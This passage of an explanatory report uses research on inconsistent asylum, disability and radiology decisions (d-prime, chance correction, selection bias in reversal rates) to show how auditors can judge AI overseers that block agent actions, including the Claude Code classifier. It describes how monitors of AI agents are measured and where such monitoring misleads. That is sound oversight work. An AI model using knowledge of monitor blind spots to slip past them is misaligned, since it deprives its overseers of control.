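|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked (of 1,000) | 841 | 500 | 227 |
| Harmless actions blocked (of 9,000) | 1,428 | 205 | 2,042 |
| **Block rate** | **22.7%** | **7.0%** | **22.7%** |

The first two overseers see the same evidence and read it equally well, yet one blocks three times as often as the other. The first and third have identical block rates, but the third has no discrimination. Comparing block rates would therefore flag the wrong pair, the first and second.

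Whether 1 or 2 is the better threshold depends on the costs. With *A* and *B* again the costs of a false approval and a false block, the best threshold in this example is

1 + ½ × ln(9*B* / *A*)

The 9 is the number of harmless actions for each harmful one. A threshold of 1 is ideal if a false approval is nine times as harmful as a false block, and a threshold of 2 is ideal if it is about 1.2 times as harmful. Two skilled overseers who disagree about how harmful each error is will have different block rates. More training in spotting harmful actions would not close that gap, but an agreed policy on how to weigh the two errors might.

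The usual measure of discrimination is *d′* ("d-prime"), the distance between the two means in standard deviations. An auditor who knows the right answers can calculate it from the share of harmful actions blocked, *H*, and the share of harmless actions blocked, *F*:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The result is 2 for both thresholds and 0 for the random program. Applying the formula to the error rates in the first section gives a *d′* of about 2.9 for the first stage of the Claude Code classifier and 3.6 for the full pipeline. If the normal model is roughly right, the second stage improves discrimination as well as raising the threshold. These estimates are rough because Anthropic tested the classifier on few dangerous actions.

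Threshold and discrimination can also vary together. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* measured both for six examiners who used ultrasound to look for cancer in a salivary gland. Their *d′* ranged from 0.83 to 2.52, and the two examiners with the lowest *d′* were the most willing to call a growth malignant. Six examiners are too few to establish a pattern, but a much larger study of radiologists found something similar.

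### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) studied radiologists who read chest X-rays for pneumonia at US veterans' hospitals. The hospitals assigned patients to radiologists almost at random. When a radiologist missed a case, another doctor often diagnosed the patient soon afterwards, so the researchers could count misses. They could not directly count wrong diagnoses of pneumonia, just as an auditor cannot count an AI overseer's false blocks from outcomes.

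Misses and diagnosis rates together still reveal something about skill. In terms of AI oversight, let *S* be the share of actions that are harmful, *b* the overseer's block rate and *m* the share of all actions that are harmful and approved. Then

- the overseer correctly blocks *S* − *m* of all actions, and
- the overseer wrongly blocks *b* − (*S* − *m*).

If actions reach overseers at random, *S* is the same for all of them. An overseer with both a higher *b* and a higher *m* than a colleague must therefore block fewer harmful actions and more harmless ones. That overseer is worse however the auditor weighs the two errors, and the auditor can tell this without knowing *S*.

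Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. If all the radiologists had been equally skilled, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed fewer cases, just as the overseer with a threshold of 1 misses fewer harmful actions than the one with a threshold of 2. The radiologists' skill must therefore have differed.

The researchers then fitted a model to estimate skill and threshold separately. In the model, radiologists consider a missed pneumonia worse than a false alarm, and the less skilled ones compensate by diagnosing more readily. Differences in skill account for about 40% of the variation in how readily radiologists diagnose, according to *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to research that uses such differences between decision-makers. Requiring all radiologists to diagnose at the same rate could do harm here,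 because the less skilled ones would miss even more cases if they diagnosed less often.

The 40% figure applies only to these radiologists and depends on the model. The comparison of *b* and *m* applies more easily to AI oversight, but only if a harmful approval is equally likely to be discovered whichever overseer made it. That condition fails if one overseer handles password requests and another handles file deletions, because people notice a deleted file much sooner than a leaked password. The comparison is also inconclusive when one overseer blocks more than another and misses less.

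### Subtracting chance

Some of the spread in approval rates is luck. An overseer whose true approval rate is *p* will not approve exactly that share of *n* cases, and the variance that chance adds is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Across a group of overseers,

observed variance = true variance + average of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

An auditor can therefore estimate the true variance by subtracting the last term from the observed variance. The true rates are unknown, so the auditor calculates that term from the observed rates and divides by *n* − 1 instead of *n*.

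Suppose 20 judges each decide 50 cases and all have the same true grant rate of 40%. Chance alone gives their observed rates a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points, so the lowest observed rate will typically be about 27% and the highest about 53%. If the observed standard deviation is instead 10 points, the variance is 0.0100. Chance contributes 0.0048 of that, or almost half, which leaves 0.0052, a true standard deviation of about 7 points.

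Chance inflates Fischman's lower limits for the same reason. Two judges who both have a true grant rate of 40% would show an average gap of about 8 points after 50 cases each, even if they would decide every case the same way. Fischman corrects for this by repeatedly drawing simulated samples from the data and measuring how much the estimates exceed the value they should have.

Rules that flag judges by their distance from the average need the same care. *Refugee Roulette* flags judges whose approval rates differ from their office's average by more than half of that average. This cut-off is safe when the average is 40%, because only about 0.2% of identical judges with 50 cases each would cross it by chance. If the average is 10%, about 23% would.

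In New York, judges' approval rates differ by far more than chance can explain. The judges in Fischman's comparison averaged about 92 cases each. If their rates were spread evenly from 2% to 89%, chance would account for only about 3% of the variance. In *Nationality and Court-by-Court Disparity in Asylum Decisions*, TRAC, a research centre that compiles government records, covers a larger set of 24,164 Chinese claims before 34 New York judges. Denial rates ranged from 7.3% to 92.8%, and with about 700 cases per judge, chance explains very little of that range.

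The formula assumes that cases are independent, but an agent's actions within one session are not, because one risky request may lead to dozens of similar commands. A thousand actions from 20 sessions therefore contain much less information than a thousand from separate sessions, and the simple correction will subtract too little. An auditor can allow for this by resampling whole sessions instead of single actions.

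### When there is no gap

If one model decides every case, there is no dispersion, and the smallest error rate an auditor can prove from approval rates is zero. The largest possible error rate is 100% if every case has a right answer. The auditor could not tell from the approval rate whether the model was perfect or always wrong without knowing how many cases deserved approval.

Removing dispersion can even increase error. In Fischman's court of seven judges, suppose 30% of applicants deserve asylum and the average error is at its minimum of 12.9%. If the court replaced all seven judges with copies of the strictest one, who grants 10%, every applicant would get the same treatment, but the court would be wrong in at least 20% of cases.

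Disagreement can also increase when accuracy improves. Fischman imagines two judges who decide every case wrongly in the same way. Adding a third judge who decides every case correctly creates inconsistency but reduces the average error from 100% to 67%. Similarly, a company that adds a second, better model to its oversight will see disagreement rise from zero. The disagreements show which cases are worth checking, but someone has to establish the right answer in a sample of them before the company can tell which model is better. The company also has to check cases on which the models agree, since both may make the same mistakes.

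## Appeal records from asylum and Social Security cases

### Harsh judges with ordinary reversal rates

Records from the immigration courts suggest a pattern similar to the invented example of Judge B, who made more mistakes than Judge A but had a lower reversal rate. In *The Failure of Immigration Appeals*, Hausman (2016) asked whether appeals even out the differences between harsh and lenient immigration judges. He obtained the courts' internal database through a freedom of information request and tracked decisions in more than 2 million cases from the early 1990s to 2014. He studied only people whom the government never detained during their proceedings.

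The comparison relies on cases being assigned to judges at random, so that harsh and lenient judges hear cases of similar strength. Fragomen's *New Study Reveals Surprising Data on Certain Immigration Appeals* (2015), a law firm's summary of Hausman's draft, reports that in some courts the chance of a removal order varied by up to 40 percentage points from judge to judge.

The harsher judges ordered removal up to three times as often as their colleagues, but the Board of Immigration Appeals and the federal courts were no more likely to overturn their orders.

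This is surprising. Suppose a lenient judge orders removal in 20 of 100 cases and a harsh one in 60. If they rank the cases in roughly the same order, the harsh judge's 60 include the lenient judge's 20, plus 40 in which the lenient judge would not have ordered removal. Those 40 orders are presumably more doubtful, so the harsh judge should be reversed more often on appeal.

Hausman's explanation is that the Board seldom reviews the doubtful orders. Harsh judges are also impatient, and in some courts, being assigned an impatient judge ends a case months or even years sooner, according to Stanford University's *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, Stanford research shows*. A lawyer costs thousands of dollars, and people need time to save the money or find a cheaper one. Those whose cases end before they can hire a lawyer rarely appeal. The Board therefore hears mostly from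 people who had a lawyer and had applied for permission to stay, and it reviews a disproportionate number of orders by the more generous judges.

Hausman and Srikantiah (2016), in *Time, Due Process, and Representation*, measured how much time matters for finding a lawyer. In July 2014, the immigration courts began moving the cases of children and families to the front of the queue, eventually reaching more than 57,000 cases. Judges almost always grant a first postponement, called a continuance, to someone who arrives without a lawyer. They do this before considering the merits, so the strength of the case shouldn't affect how long the continuance is. The length varied partly because of random scheduling and partly because of the habits of courts and judges. It averaged more than 150 days in Chicago and less than 50 in Atlanta.

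Just over 20% of those who got one month had a lawyer by the second hearing, compared with nearly 40% of those who got two months. Beyond about 100 days, extra time made less difference. The figures cover only children and families in a short period, so the effect may have been larger or smaller in Hausman's 2 million cases, but they support the step in his argument that would otherwise be easiest to doubt.

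The reversal rates might also be equal because the Board defers so heavily to immigration judges that it overturns few orders from anyone. Or the lenient judges might be too lenient and the extra 40 removal orders correct, in which case the reversal rates would be accurate. The evidence on speed and lawyers makes selection a likely part of the explanation, but it doesn't show how many of the unappealed orders were wrong.

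The simplest of Hausman's proposed remedies is for the Board to review a random sample of cases as well as the ones people appeal, as Social Security's Appeals Council already does. He would have the Board pay special attention to continuances. Judges usually decide these in a short exchange, so the Board could check many of them from transcripts before the decisions cause harm.

Hausman would also change the standard of review. The Board overturns a refusal to grant a continuance only if the refusal caused "actual prejudice and harm" and materially affected the outcome. But someone who couldn't find a lawyer because the judge refused to wait will struggle to prove this, or to appeal at all. The people who appeal are, on average, those the refusal harmed least. He would have reviewers ask instead whether the person acted reasonably, how much the delay would inconvenience the court and how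 many continuances the person had already received.

The same problem would arise if an AI company reviewed a blocked action only when the user could show what harm the block had caused, which would be hard to show because the action never ran.

Two other remedies would help people get as far as an appeal. The first is simpler paperwork. At the time, a common application for permission to stay was eight pages long, had to be in English and cost $100 unless the judge waived the fee. Strict judges could reject applications that others would accept, so simpler requirements would also reduce the differences between judges. The second remedy, and the most ambitious, is for the government to pay for lawyers.

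### Federal judges and the disability cases they send back

A 2014 inspector general's report used remand and reversal rates as a proxy for the quality of Social Security disability decisions, according to the Mercatus Center, a research institute. The judges who approved the fewest claims had rates similar to the average judge's, and the Mercatus Center concluded that they did not appear to be less accurate. Hausman's findings call into question this practice of inferring accuracy from reversal rates.

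That doesn't follow if selection hides their mistakes, although Hausman's mechanism is probably weaker in disability cases. *Inconsistency and Angst in District Court Resolution of Social Security Disability Appeals* (Krent and Morris, 2016) reports that claimants had a representative at 77% of hearings between 2009 and 2011. The strictest judges weren't rushing either, since eight of the 12 with the lowest approval rates decided fewer cases than their peers.

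Claimants face other obstacles to appealing. A claimant may have spent more than 1,000 days on a claim before reaching federal court, and many lawyers earn more from agency hearings than from court work. Someone whose health has worsened can file a new claim, but only by dropping any pending appeal. It is unclear whether these obstacles affect some judges' claimants more than others.

Reversal rates in disability cases also depend heavily on who reviews them. Krent and Morris collected 10,743 federal court rulings on disability denials from 2010 to 2012. Some came from district judges and others from the magistrate judges who assist them. Both groups reversed or sent back an average of 40% of cases, but individuals varied widely:

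| | District judges | Magistrate judges |
|---|---|---|
| Number with at least five rulings | 342 | 280 |
| Median rulings per judge | 11 | 18 |
| Average remand rate | 40% | 40% |
| Lowest quarter of judges | up to 20% | up to 22% |
| Highest quarter of judges | 57% and over | 56% and over |
| Standard deviation | 23 points | 21 points |

The approval rates of Social Security's judges had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Krent and Morris concluded that the federal judges were substantially less consistent than the agency judges they review.

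Much of that difference is probably due to chance. A judge who remands 40% of cases in the long run has an 8% chance of remanding none of the first five. Subtracting the variance due to chance lowers the district judges' standard deviation from 23 points to roughly 18. The agency's judges decide hundreds of cases a year, so chance adds very little to their standard deviation of 15 points. The district judges may still be less consistent, but the gap shrinks from 8 points to roughly 3.

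The remaining differences are real. Among district judges with enough cases to compare across years, 54% of those in the top quarter in any year were there in at least two years. Krent and Morris found no explanation for the differences in the judges' age, sex, race or experience. Democratic appointees remanded slightly more often than Republican appointees, 42% against 38%.

The best predictor was the circuit, the regional group of courts to which a judge belongs. It accounted for about a sixth of the variance in both groups. District judges in the Seventh, Ninth and Tenth Circuits remanded almost twice as often as those in the First and Fourth. Average remand rates were around 30% in several circuits and above 50% in others. A Social Security judge with 16 court cases a year would get about five remands at the lower rate and at least eight at the higher one, even if the decisions were equally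 good.

Krent and Morris attribute part of the gap to legal doctrine. The agency publishes a list of medical conditions that qualify for benefits. If an agency judge fails to mention a listed condition that might match the claimant's, courts in the Third and Tenth Circuits automatically remand the case, while courts in the Eighth do not. But Krent and Morris think the tone of appeals judges matters far more. Where appeals judges have been openly hostile to the agency's decisions, the district judges below them seem to review those decisions more strictly.

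*Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, by Jonah Gelbach and David Marcus, suggests another cause. In a report for a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, Gelbach and Marcus found that circuit boundaries explain only some of the difference in remand rates between districts. Judges within a district tend to remand at similar rates. After ruling out several other causes, they hypothesised that the quality of Social Security decisions varies from place to place, so some districts receive weaker decisions to review.

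Krent and Morris's account implies that a high remand rate in Chicago mostly reflects the strictness of the Seventh Circuit, while Gelbach and Marcus's implies that it partly reflects the work of the agency's judges there. Both could be true, and remand rates alone cannot separate the two effects when each group of agency judges has its own group of reviewers. Giving the same files to judges in different circuits would test this directly. An AI company can do something similar by sending a shared sample of decisions to all its reviewers.

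A reviewer's reversal rate can depend on whether they are advising or deciding. Magistrate judges sometimes make the final decision and sometimes only advise a district judge, who follows the advice about 95% of the time. Krent and Morris found that the 60 magistrate judges with at least five cases of each kind favoured a remand in 45% of cases when advising and 33% when deciding. Magistrate judges make the final decision only if the parties consent, so the two sets of cases may differ. Still, an auditor should not assume that a reviewer applies the same standard in both roles.

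Remands reflect more than the reviewer's preferences, however. A 2007 government audit found that Social Security judges eventually granted benefits to 66% of claimants who won a remand. Some of those claimants may have become sicker or found new evidence after the denial, so the figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of the original denials were wrong.

### Looking for recurring faults

Gelbach and Marcus think courts can use appeals to find recurring faults in an agency, and that this is a better justification for court review than correcting mistakes one at a time. Courts remand only 2% to 3% of denials, or roughly six a year for each Social Security judge, so a judge concerned only with the numbers has little reason to change.

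Correcting individual mistakes through the courts is also expensive. In fiscal year 2015 the agency paid about $38 million to the lawyers of claimants who won in court, enough to employ about 240 more judges. If the lighter workload led each judge to make even seven fewer mistakes a year, hiring the additional judges would do more good than the courts' corrections.

But hiring more judges would not fix a bad policy. Until 2012, Social Security gave its judges a standard paragraph for their written decisions that made it look as if they had assessed the claimant's credibility improperly. A judge with more time would still have used it. A single remand over the paragraph might look like one judge's mistake, but a court that saw the same paragraph repeatedly could identify the template as the cause.

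Gelbach and Marcus call one-off mistakes "errors" and recurring faults "problems". A problem can be a bad policy, or a bad judge or office that an agency cannot or will not deal with. Some problems are obvious from the totals. After the Social Security Administration cut off benefits for hundreds of thousands of people in the early 1980s, the court remand rate rose from 19% in 1980 to nearly 60% in 1984. The causes included the agency's policies on mental impairments and on reviewing people who already received benefits.

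For less obvious problems, Gelbach and Marcus propose a table with a row for each judge and a column for each alleged fault, such as ignoring a doctor's opinion. Each cell shows how often the court agreed when an appeal alleged that fault by that judge. High figures across a row suggest a problem with that judge, high figures for everyone in one office suggest a problem with the office, and high figures down a column suggest a bad policy. These patterns are a reason to investigate, but Gelbach and Marcus warn against treating them as proof.

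They knew of no court that used such a table, but Social Security has the data for one. By 2011, its software required staff to enter a reason for every remand, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office.

Sample sizes also favour this approach over ranking individuals. An average judge has about 48 court cases in three years. If these are split evenly among six types of fault, there are eight per type, which is too few to say much about the judge. An average hearing office has about nine judges and would have about 430 cases, or 72 per type. A faulty national template would appear in thousands of cases.

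Gelbach and Marcus also argue that outside review is necessary, because an agency's own appeal board has to follow the agency's policy and will uphold every decision that complies with it. A reviewing model with the same instructions as the overseer it checks would similarly miss problems with those instructions.

Hausman's findings show a weakness in the table. Gelbach and Marcus expect the obstacles to reaching court to discourage weak claims, since people with strong ones are more likely to persist. They note that federal courts sent back 43% of disability appeals between 2011 and 2015, while the agency's random checks of approvals raised concerns in only about a fifth. But in immigration court, one of the main obstacles is finding a lawyer in time, and a hasty judge can make that impossible. Such a judge might have few appeals in the table and an ordinary success rate.

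Selection hides a bad template less effectively, because the template also appears in appeals by people with lawyers. The exception is a policy that prevents appeals. When the immigration courts sped up the cases of children and families in 2014, the median first continuance dropped from 94 days to 78, which left less time to find a lawyer. Hausman and Srikantiah note that the case law on how long a continuance should be is underdeveloped because people who lack lawyers and are deported quickly rarely appeal.

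Each row would be more useful with the number of denials and the share appealed. An office with many denials and few appeals deserves a closer look even if its remand rate is ordinary, and reviewers could start with a random sample of its decisions.

Even a company with only one model overseer can make this kind of table, with contested blocks grouped by the type of action and the reason for the block. If users win most disputes about deleting old branches and few about sending passwords, the deletion rule probably needs work. The company would still need to sample the types of block that users don't bother to contest.

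### When the reviewer changes

A judge's reversal rate can also change because reviewers change how they work. In 2002 the Attorney General introduced faster procedures at the Board of Immigration Appeals, and members' time for an average case fell as low as seven to ten minutes. The Board sent far fewer decisions back to immigration judges, even as the judges' work drew scathing criticism. Immigrants turned to the federal courts, where appeals rose from 1,760 in 2001 to 12,349 in 2005.

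The surge in cases then changed how some courts worked. The Ninth Circuit routed 60% of its immigration cases to staff attorneys, who gave short presentations to panels of judges. A panel would decide 100 to 150 cases in two or three days, usually without reading any of the material beforehand. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* reports that immigrants' success rate appears to have fallen sharply between 2002 and 2006. An immigration judge could therefore have been reversed less often at both levels without deciding cases any better.

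Social Security faces the same problem because it uses the share of its judges' decisions that the Appeals Council agrees with as an indicator of their performance. That share will rise if the judges improve, but also if the Council defers to them more.

Reviewers can change with experience too. Stobb and Kennedy (2024), in *Judicial Specialization and Deference in Asylum Cases*, examined more than 4,000 asylum cases that the federal courts of appeals decided between 2002 and 2017. Judges who had heard more asylum appeals from the Board were more willing to challenge its decisions and to follow their own policy preferences. The effect was particularly strong on issues where judges are supposed to defer to the agency's expertise.

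Stobb and Kennedy's explanation is that a judge new to asylum law has to rely on the agency's account of a complicated file, while a more experienced judge knows which parts matter and can disagree with more confidence. They expected this confidence to lead liberal judges in particular to send more denials back. Krent and Morris found no link between remand rates and a judge's years on the bench, but years are a crude measure of how many cases of one type a judge has seen.

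People who review an AI overseer's decisions may change as they learn its habits, though not necessarily in the same direction. Stobb and Kennedy also considered that repeated contact might make judges trust the agency more. If a model's reversal rate drifts, an auditor should check whether the reviewers have changed before concluding that the model has.

The Board has changed much more abruptly since 2025. In February of that year, the administration told several Biden appointees that it was eliminating their positions. The Board went from 26 members to 15, of whom 13 took office during one of President Trump's two terms, according to WFAE (2026). The Board published 70 decisions in 2025. Published decisions set precedents that bind the country's 600 immigration judges, as the Brennan Center's *The Empty Promise of the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026) explains.

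The government won 97% of the published cases in 2025, according to an NPR analysis in OPB's *An immigration court few have heard of is quietly shaping policy* (2026). In one of its two losses, the government's lawyers had failed to appear at the initial hearing. By March 2026, it had won 20 of the 21 cases NPR had tracked that year. The government has usually done well in published cases, but the 2025 rate was at least 30 percentage points above the 16-year average, according to Michigan Public's *Justice Department makes it easier to deport those with DACA status* (2026).

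The 97% figure covers only published decisions, which officials select. The Board decides more than 25,000 appeals a year on the merits, so the 70 published decisions are less than 0.3% of its work. The Attorney General can designate decisions as precedents, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *BIA and AG Precedents Since January 2025* (2026) marks the ones the Attorney General designated. The figure therefore shows the direction in which the Board and the Attorney General are moving the law, but it isn't a reversal rate and doesn't measure how often the Board sides with the government in ordinary cases.

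The turnover is an obvious explanation for the shift, but judges' decisions do not always depend on who appointed them. *Executive Control*, a study of the immigration courts in Trump's first term, found that the judges he appointed were no more likely than their colleagues to order removal. The finding may not apply to the Board, because precedents leave more room to reshape the law than ordinary hearings do.

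Michigan Public reports that government lawyers have also begun to appeal more often. Together, more government appeals and a more sympathetic Board could greatly change how immigration judges compare with one another.

Suppose two judges each decide 400 cases. The lenient one grants 300 and the strict one grants 100. At first, applicants appeal 60% of denials and win 20% of those appeals, while the government appeals 5% of grants and wins 40% of its appeals. Under a new board, applicants still appeal 60% of denials but win only 5% of those appeals, while the government appeals 20% of grants and wins 75% of its appeals.

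| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals under the old board | 18 of 75 appeals | 38 of 185 appeals |
| **Old reversal rate** | **24%** | **21%** |
| Reversals under the new board | 48 of 120 appeals | 24 of 200 appeals |
| **New reversal rate** | **40%** | **12%** |

Under the old board, the two judges look about equally good. Under the new one, the lenient judge's reversal rate is more than three times the strict judge's, although neither has changed how they decide cases. If the new board enforces the law more accurately, the gap could reflect mistakes that the old board missed. If it is simply less willing to grant asylum, the gap mostly measures how far each judge's views are from the board's.

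Real judges would probably adapt. The new precedents bind them, and they may grant fewer claims to avoid reversal. Their reversal rates would then fall again as they came to agree with the board, whether or not the board was right.

Calculating separate rates for grants and denials would at least show what had happened. In this example, the success rate of appeals against denials falls from 20% to 5% for both judges, while the rate for appeals against grants rises from 40% to 75%. When every judge's rates change in the same way at once, the reviewer is the most likely cause. An AI company that replaces its reviewing model can check this directly by running the new model on a sample of decisions the old one reviewed.

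## Randomly assigned cases: how far judges' grant rates differ

Grant rates are most informative where a court assigns cases at random, because an auditor can then compare its judges without measuring the strength of each case. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* compares random assignment to a drug trial in which asylum seekers receive different judges instead of different drugs. Every judge should get about the same share of applicants with lawyers, convincing evidence or invented stories, even though no database records the last two.

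The more randomly assigned cases two judges hear, the closer their shares of deserving applicants will usually be. If 40% of a court's applicants deserve asylum and each judge hears 100 cases, the two shares will usually be within 14 percentage points of each other. With 1,000 cases each, they will usually be within about 4 points. TRAC publishes rates only for judges with at least 100 asylum decisions.

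### Where random assignment fails

Court administrators normally assign immigration cases to judges so as to keep workloads even, without regard to the merits of the cases. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found few exceptions in 2007. For example, some courts sent the cases of unaccompanied children to one designated judge, and returning cases usually went back to the judge who first heard them. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) warns that specialised dockets have since become more common.

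Detention makes a particularly large difference to grant rates. Between fiscal years 2012 and 2017, one New York judge granted asylum in 91% of 665 cases in the main court and in 30% of 122 cases on the docket for detained immigrants. An auditor who compared that judge's detained cases with a similarly lenient colleague's main-court cases would find a gap of about 60 points that had little to do with the judges.

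Comparisons can also mislead when judges served at different times, because TRAC combines six years of decisions to get enough cases per judge. Suppose every judge in a court grants 50% of claims in the first three years and 20% in the next three. A judge who retires halfway through will have a rate of 50%, and the replacement will have a rate of 20%, even though the two would have decided every case the same way.

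Some cases also end before the judge decides them, like the withdrawn asylum claims that Fischman counted as denials. In Social Security hearings, judges dismiss about 16% of claims, for instance because the claimant missed the hearing, and approval rates usually leave out these dismissals. A judge who approves 50 claims, denies 40 and dismisses 10 has an approval rate of 56%. If the judge had denied those 10 instead of dismissing them, the rate would be 50%.

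An auditor must also know what each recorded outcome means. Taylor (2008), in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, describes a study that gave asylum officers a grant rate of 91% because they formally denied only 9% of cases. Officers may deny a claim only if the applicant has legal immigration status. They refer most unsuccessful applicants to an immigration judge, and the study counted those referrals as grants. An AI overseer's approval rate would be too high for the same reason if it counted actions the overseer passed on to a person as approvals.

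### Miami and the asylum offices

*Refugee Roulette* made these comparisons at all four levels of the asylum system. It covers 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers over seven years and 126,000 by the Board of Immigration Appeals over six, as well as decisions by immigration judges and federal appeals courts. To make caseloads more alike, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues focused on countries with more than 500 applicants a year and a national grant rate of at least 30%. They also removed detained applicants from the immigration court figures as far as the data allowed.

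The best-known example in *Refugee Roulette* comes from the Miami immigration court, where Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. Half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians that differed from the court's average by more than half of that average.

When the researchers pooled all the selected countries, only 8 of the 24 Miami judges were that far from the average. Pooling hid disagreement in the asylum offices too. In one office, labeled Region C in the study, 9% of officers were outliers for all the selected countries combined, but 15 of 39 (38%) were outliers for Indian claims, with grant rates from 3% to 88%. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest that the officers may have disagreed about how much persecution or fraud there was in Indian cases.

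Offices with similar grant rates also differed greatly in consistency:

| Asylum office | Grant rate | Share of officers who were outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Region A | 35% | 6% |
| Region G | 38% | 35% |
| Region E | 26% | 18% |
| Region H | 26% | 51% |

The table pairs offices with similar grant rates because the definition of an outlier depends on the office's average. In Region H, an officer counted as an outlier if they granted less than 13% or more than 39% of claims. In Region D, which granted 62% of claims, the limits were 31% and 93%, and only 2% of officers were outliers. The definition therefore accounts for part of the difference between D and H, but not for the difference between E and H, which have similar grant rates.

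One Region H officer decided 273 Chinese claims and granted none, while the office as a whole granted 15% of Chinese claims. Chance cannot plausibly explain that record. Differences in where Chinese migrants settle might explain why one office grants more claims than another, but not why officers in the same office differ. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues think training and supervision could account for the consistency of the best offices.

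### Adding statistical controls

The study also looked for causes and found that an applicant's chances varied with the quality of legal representation, the judge's gender and the judge's previous jobs. Taylor objected that it did not isolate these effects. Male and female judges had different work histories, so a gap between men and women might be a gap between former prosecutors and former defence lawyers. A multivariate model can address this by estimating each factor's effect with the others held constant, although Taylor notes that these models can also give misleading results when the groups are very different.

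Taylor therefore called the findings on causes preliminary, but accepted that the study had convincingly documented the gaps. Random assignment of cases makes it fair to compare two judges in one court without any model. But judges' gender and careers are not randomly assigned, so random assignment of cases is not enough to make a comparison of male and female judges fair.

GAO's *U.S. Asylum System* (2008) supplied a multivariate analysis. It covered more than 198,000 decisions between October 1994 and April 2007, from 19 immigration courts and applicants from 20 countries. GAO identified nine factors that affected outcomes:

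- whether the applicant came forward voluntarily or applied during deportation proceedings
- the applicant's nationality
- the period in which the judge decided the case
- whether the applicant had a representative
- whether the applicant applied within a year of arriving
- whether the application included dependants
- whether the government had ever detained the applicant
- the judge's gender
- the judge's length of experience

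Large gaps remained after GAO controlled for these factors. In 14 of the 19 courts, applicants who had come forward voluntarily were at least four times as likely to win before the most generous judge as before the strictest. The same was true in 13 courts for people already in deportation proceedings.

"Four times as likely" appears to refer to odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, because GAO's models compare odds. An applicant with a 67% chance of winning before one judge has odds of 2 to 1, four times the odds of an applicant with a 33% chance before another. The more generous judge in this example grants only twice as many claims, though that is still a large gap.

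GAO had no data on the merits of claims, which weakens comparisons between cities much more than comparisons between judges who draw cases at random from the same pool. GAO found that voluntary applicants in San Francisco were 12 times as likely to win as those in Atlanta, and stronger claims in San Francisco could explain some of that difference. GAO's follow-up, *Asylum* (2016), analysed 595,795 applications completed between fiscal years 1995 and 2014 and still found variation across both courts and judges.

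### Social Security judges

Social Security assigns cases to judges in rotation. A judge who has just decided a case receives the oldest one waiting in the office, so judges and claimants don't choose each other. Exceptions include cases involving terminal illness and claims strong enough to approve without a hearing.

GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) used this system to compare judges' approval rates from fiscal year 2007 to 2015. GAO started with 6.3 million records and removed most cases that the agency does not assign by rotation, as well as dismissals, children's claims and decisions from a judge's first year, which left 3.3 million decisions. The approval rate of a judge at the 95th percentile was 55 percentage points higher than that of a judge at the 5th.

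GAO then held other factors constant with a model of this form:

log(*π* / (1 − *π*)) = *x* + *j* + *o* + *d*

Here *π* is the chance that the judge approves the claim, and *x* combines the measured factors, such as the claimant's age and education, whether the claimant has a representative, and the state's unemployment rate. The other terms are adjustments for the judge (*j*), the hearing office (*o*) and the claimant's main medical condition (*d*). The model assumes that each adjustment follows a normal distribution centered on zero.

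For a claim with average characteristics, the middle of the curve is an approval rate of 70.2%, or log-odds of 0.86. The standard deviation of *j* is 0.72. A strict judge at the 5th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations below the middle, at 0.86 − 1.645 × 0.72 = −0.33, which converts to an approval rate of 42%. The same calculation for a lenient judge at the 95th percentile gives about 88%, so the same claim's chance of approval would differ by 46 points between the two judges.

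The controls reduced the standard deviation among judges only from 0.77 to 0.72, as one would expect if the rotation already gives judges similar cases. The standard deviation among medical conditions was 0.71, so which judge heard the case mattered about as much as the claimant's diagnosis.

Controls can also remove part of a judge's effect on the outcome. For example, judges usually decide whether to call a medical expert, so a model that holds expert testimony constant may leave out the effect of that decision. When GAO refitted the model without controlling for representatives and expert witnesses, the range widened only slightly, to between 40% and 88%.

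Social Security objected that GAO had focused on extreme judges and had not weighted judges by their caseloads. GAO replied that only 2.3% of the judges heard fewer than 250 claims a year, and that its model pulls those judges' estimates towards the average. Even among the middle half of judges, grant rates ranged from 59% to 79%. Social Security officials said the differences did not surprise them, since many cases are complicated and judges decide them independently. GAO's data did not include the severity of a claimant's impairment, but assigning cases by rotation should spread severe cases evenly among the judges in an office.

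The gap narrowed from 50 points in 2007 to 45 in 2015, although GAO could not determine whether the change was statistically significant. In log-odds, the standard deviation fell proportionally more, from 0.88 to 0.62. The two measures differ because the typical approval rate fell from 76% to 62%. The 2007 rate was close enough to 100% to leave less room for differences among lenient judges. If the standard deviation had stayed at 0.88, the 2015 gap would have been about 60 points.

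Officials attributed the narrower spread in grant rates to training, quality checks and public scrutiny after a fraud case in 2011. That year the agency also began to review a random sample of approvals. The spread narrowed mainly because lenient judges approved fewer claims. The 95th percentile grant rate fell from 93% to 82%, while the 5th percentile fell from 43% to 37%. These figures do not show whether the extra denials were correct.

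### The current range

The Social Security Administration still publishes totals for each judge, and its *Public Data Files* includes a file for the year to September 25, 2026. Chronicle Legal is a private site that processes these files. Its *ALJ Approval Rates & Judge Statistics* covers the 12 months to July 2026 and includes 1,000 judges with at least 50 decisions. Their approval rates ranged from 8.6% to 98.2%, with an average of 57.6%. Chronicle Legal's *Social Security Hearing System Dashboard* shows approval rates below 50% for 281 of the judges, between 50% and 70% for 511, and above 70% for 208.

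This range of almost 90 points does not mean that judges have grown further apart since GAO's study, because GAO left out the top and bottom 5% of judges, while Chronicle Legal reports the highest and lowest rates among 1,000 judges. The gap between the highest and lowest rates also grows with the number of judges. If judges' rates follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected gap is about 23 points for five judges and 45 points for fifty.

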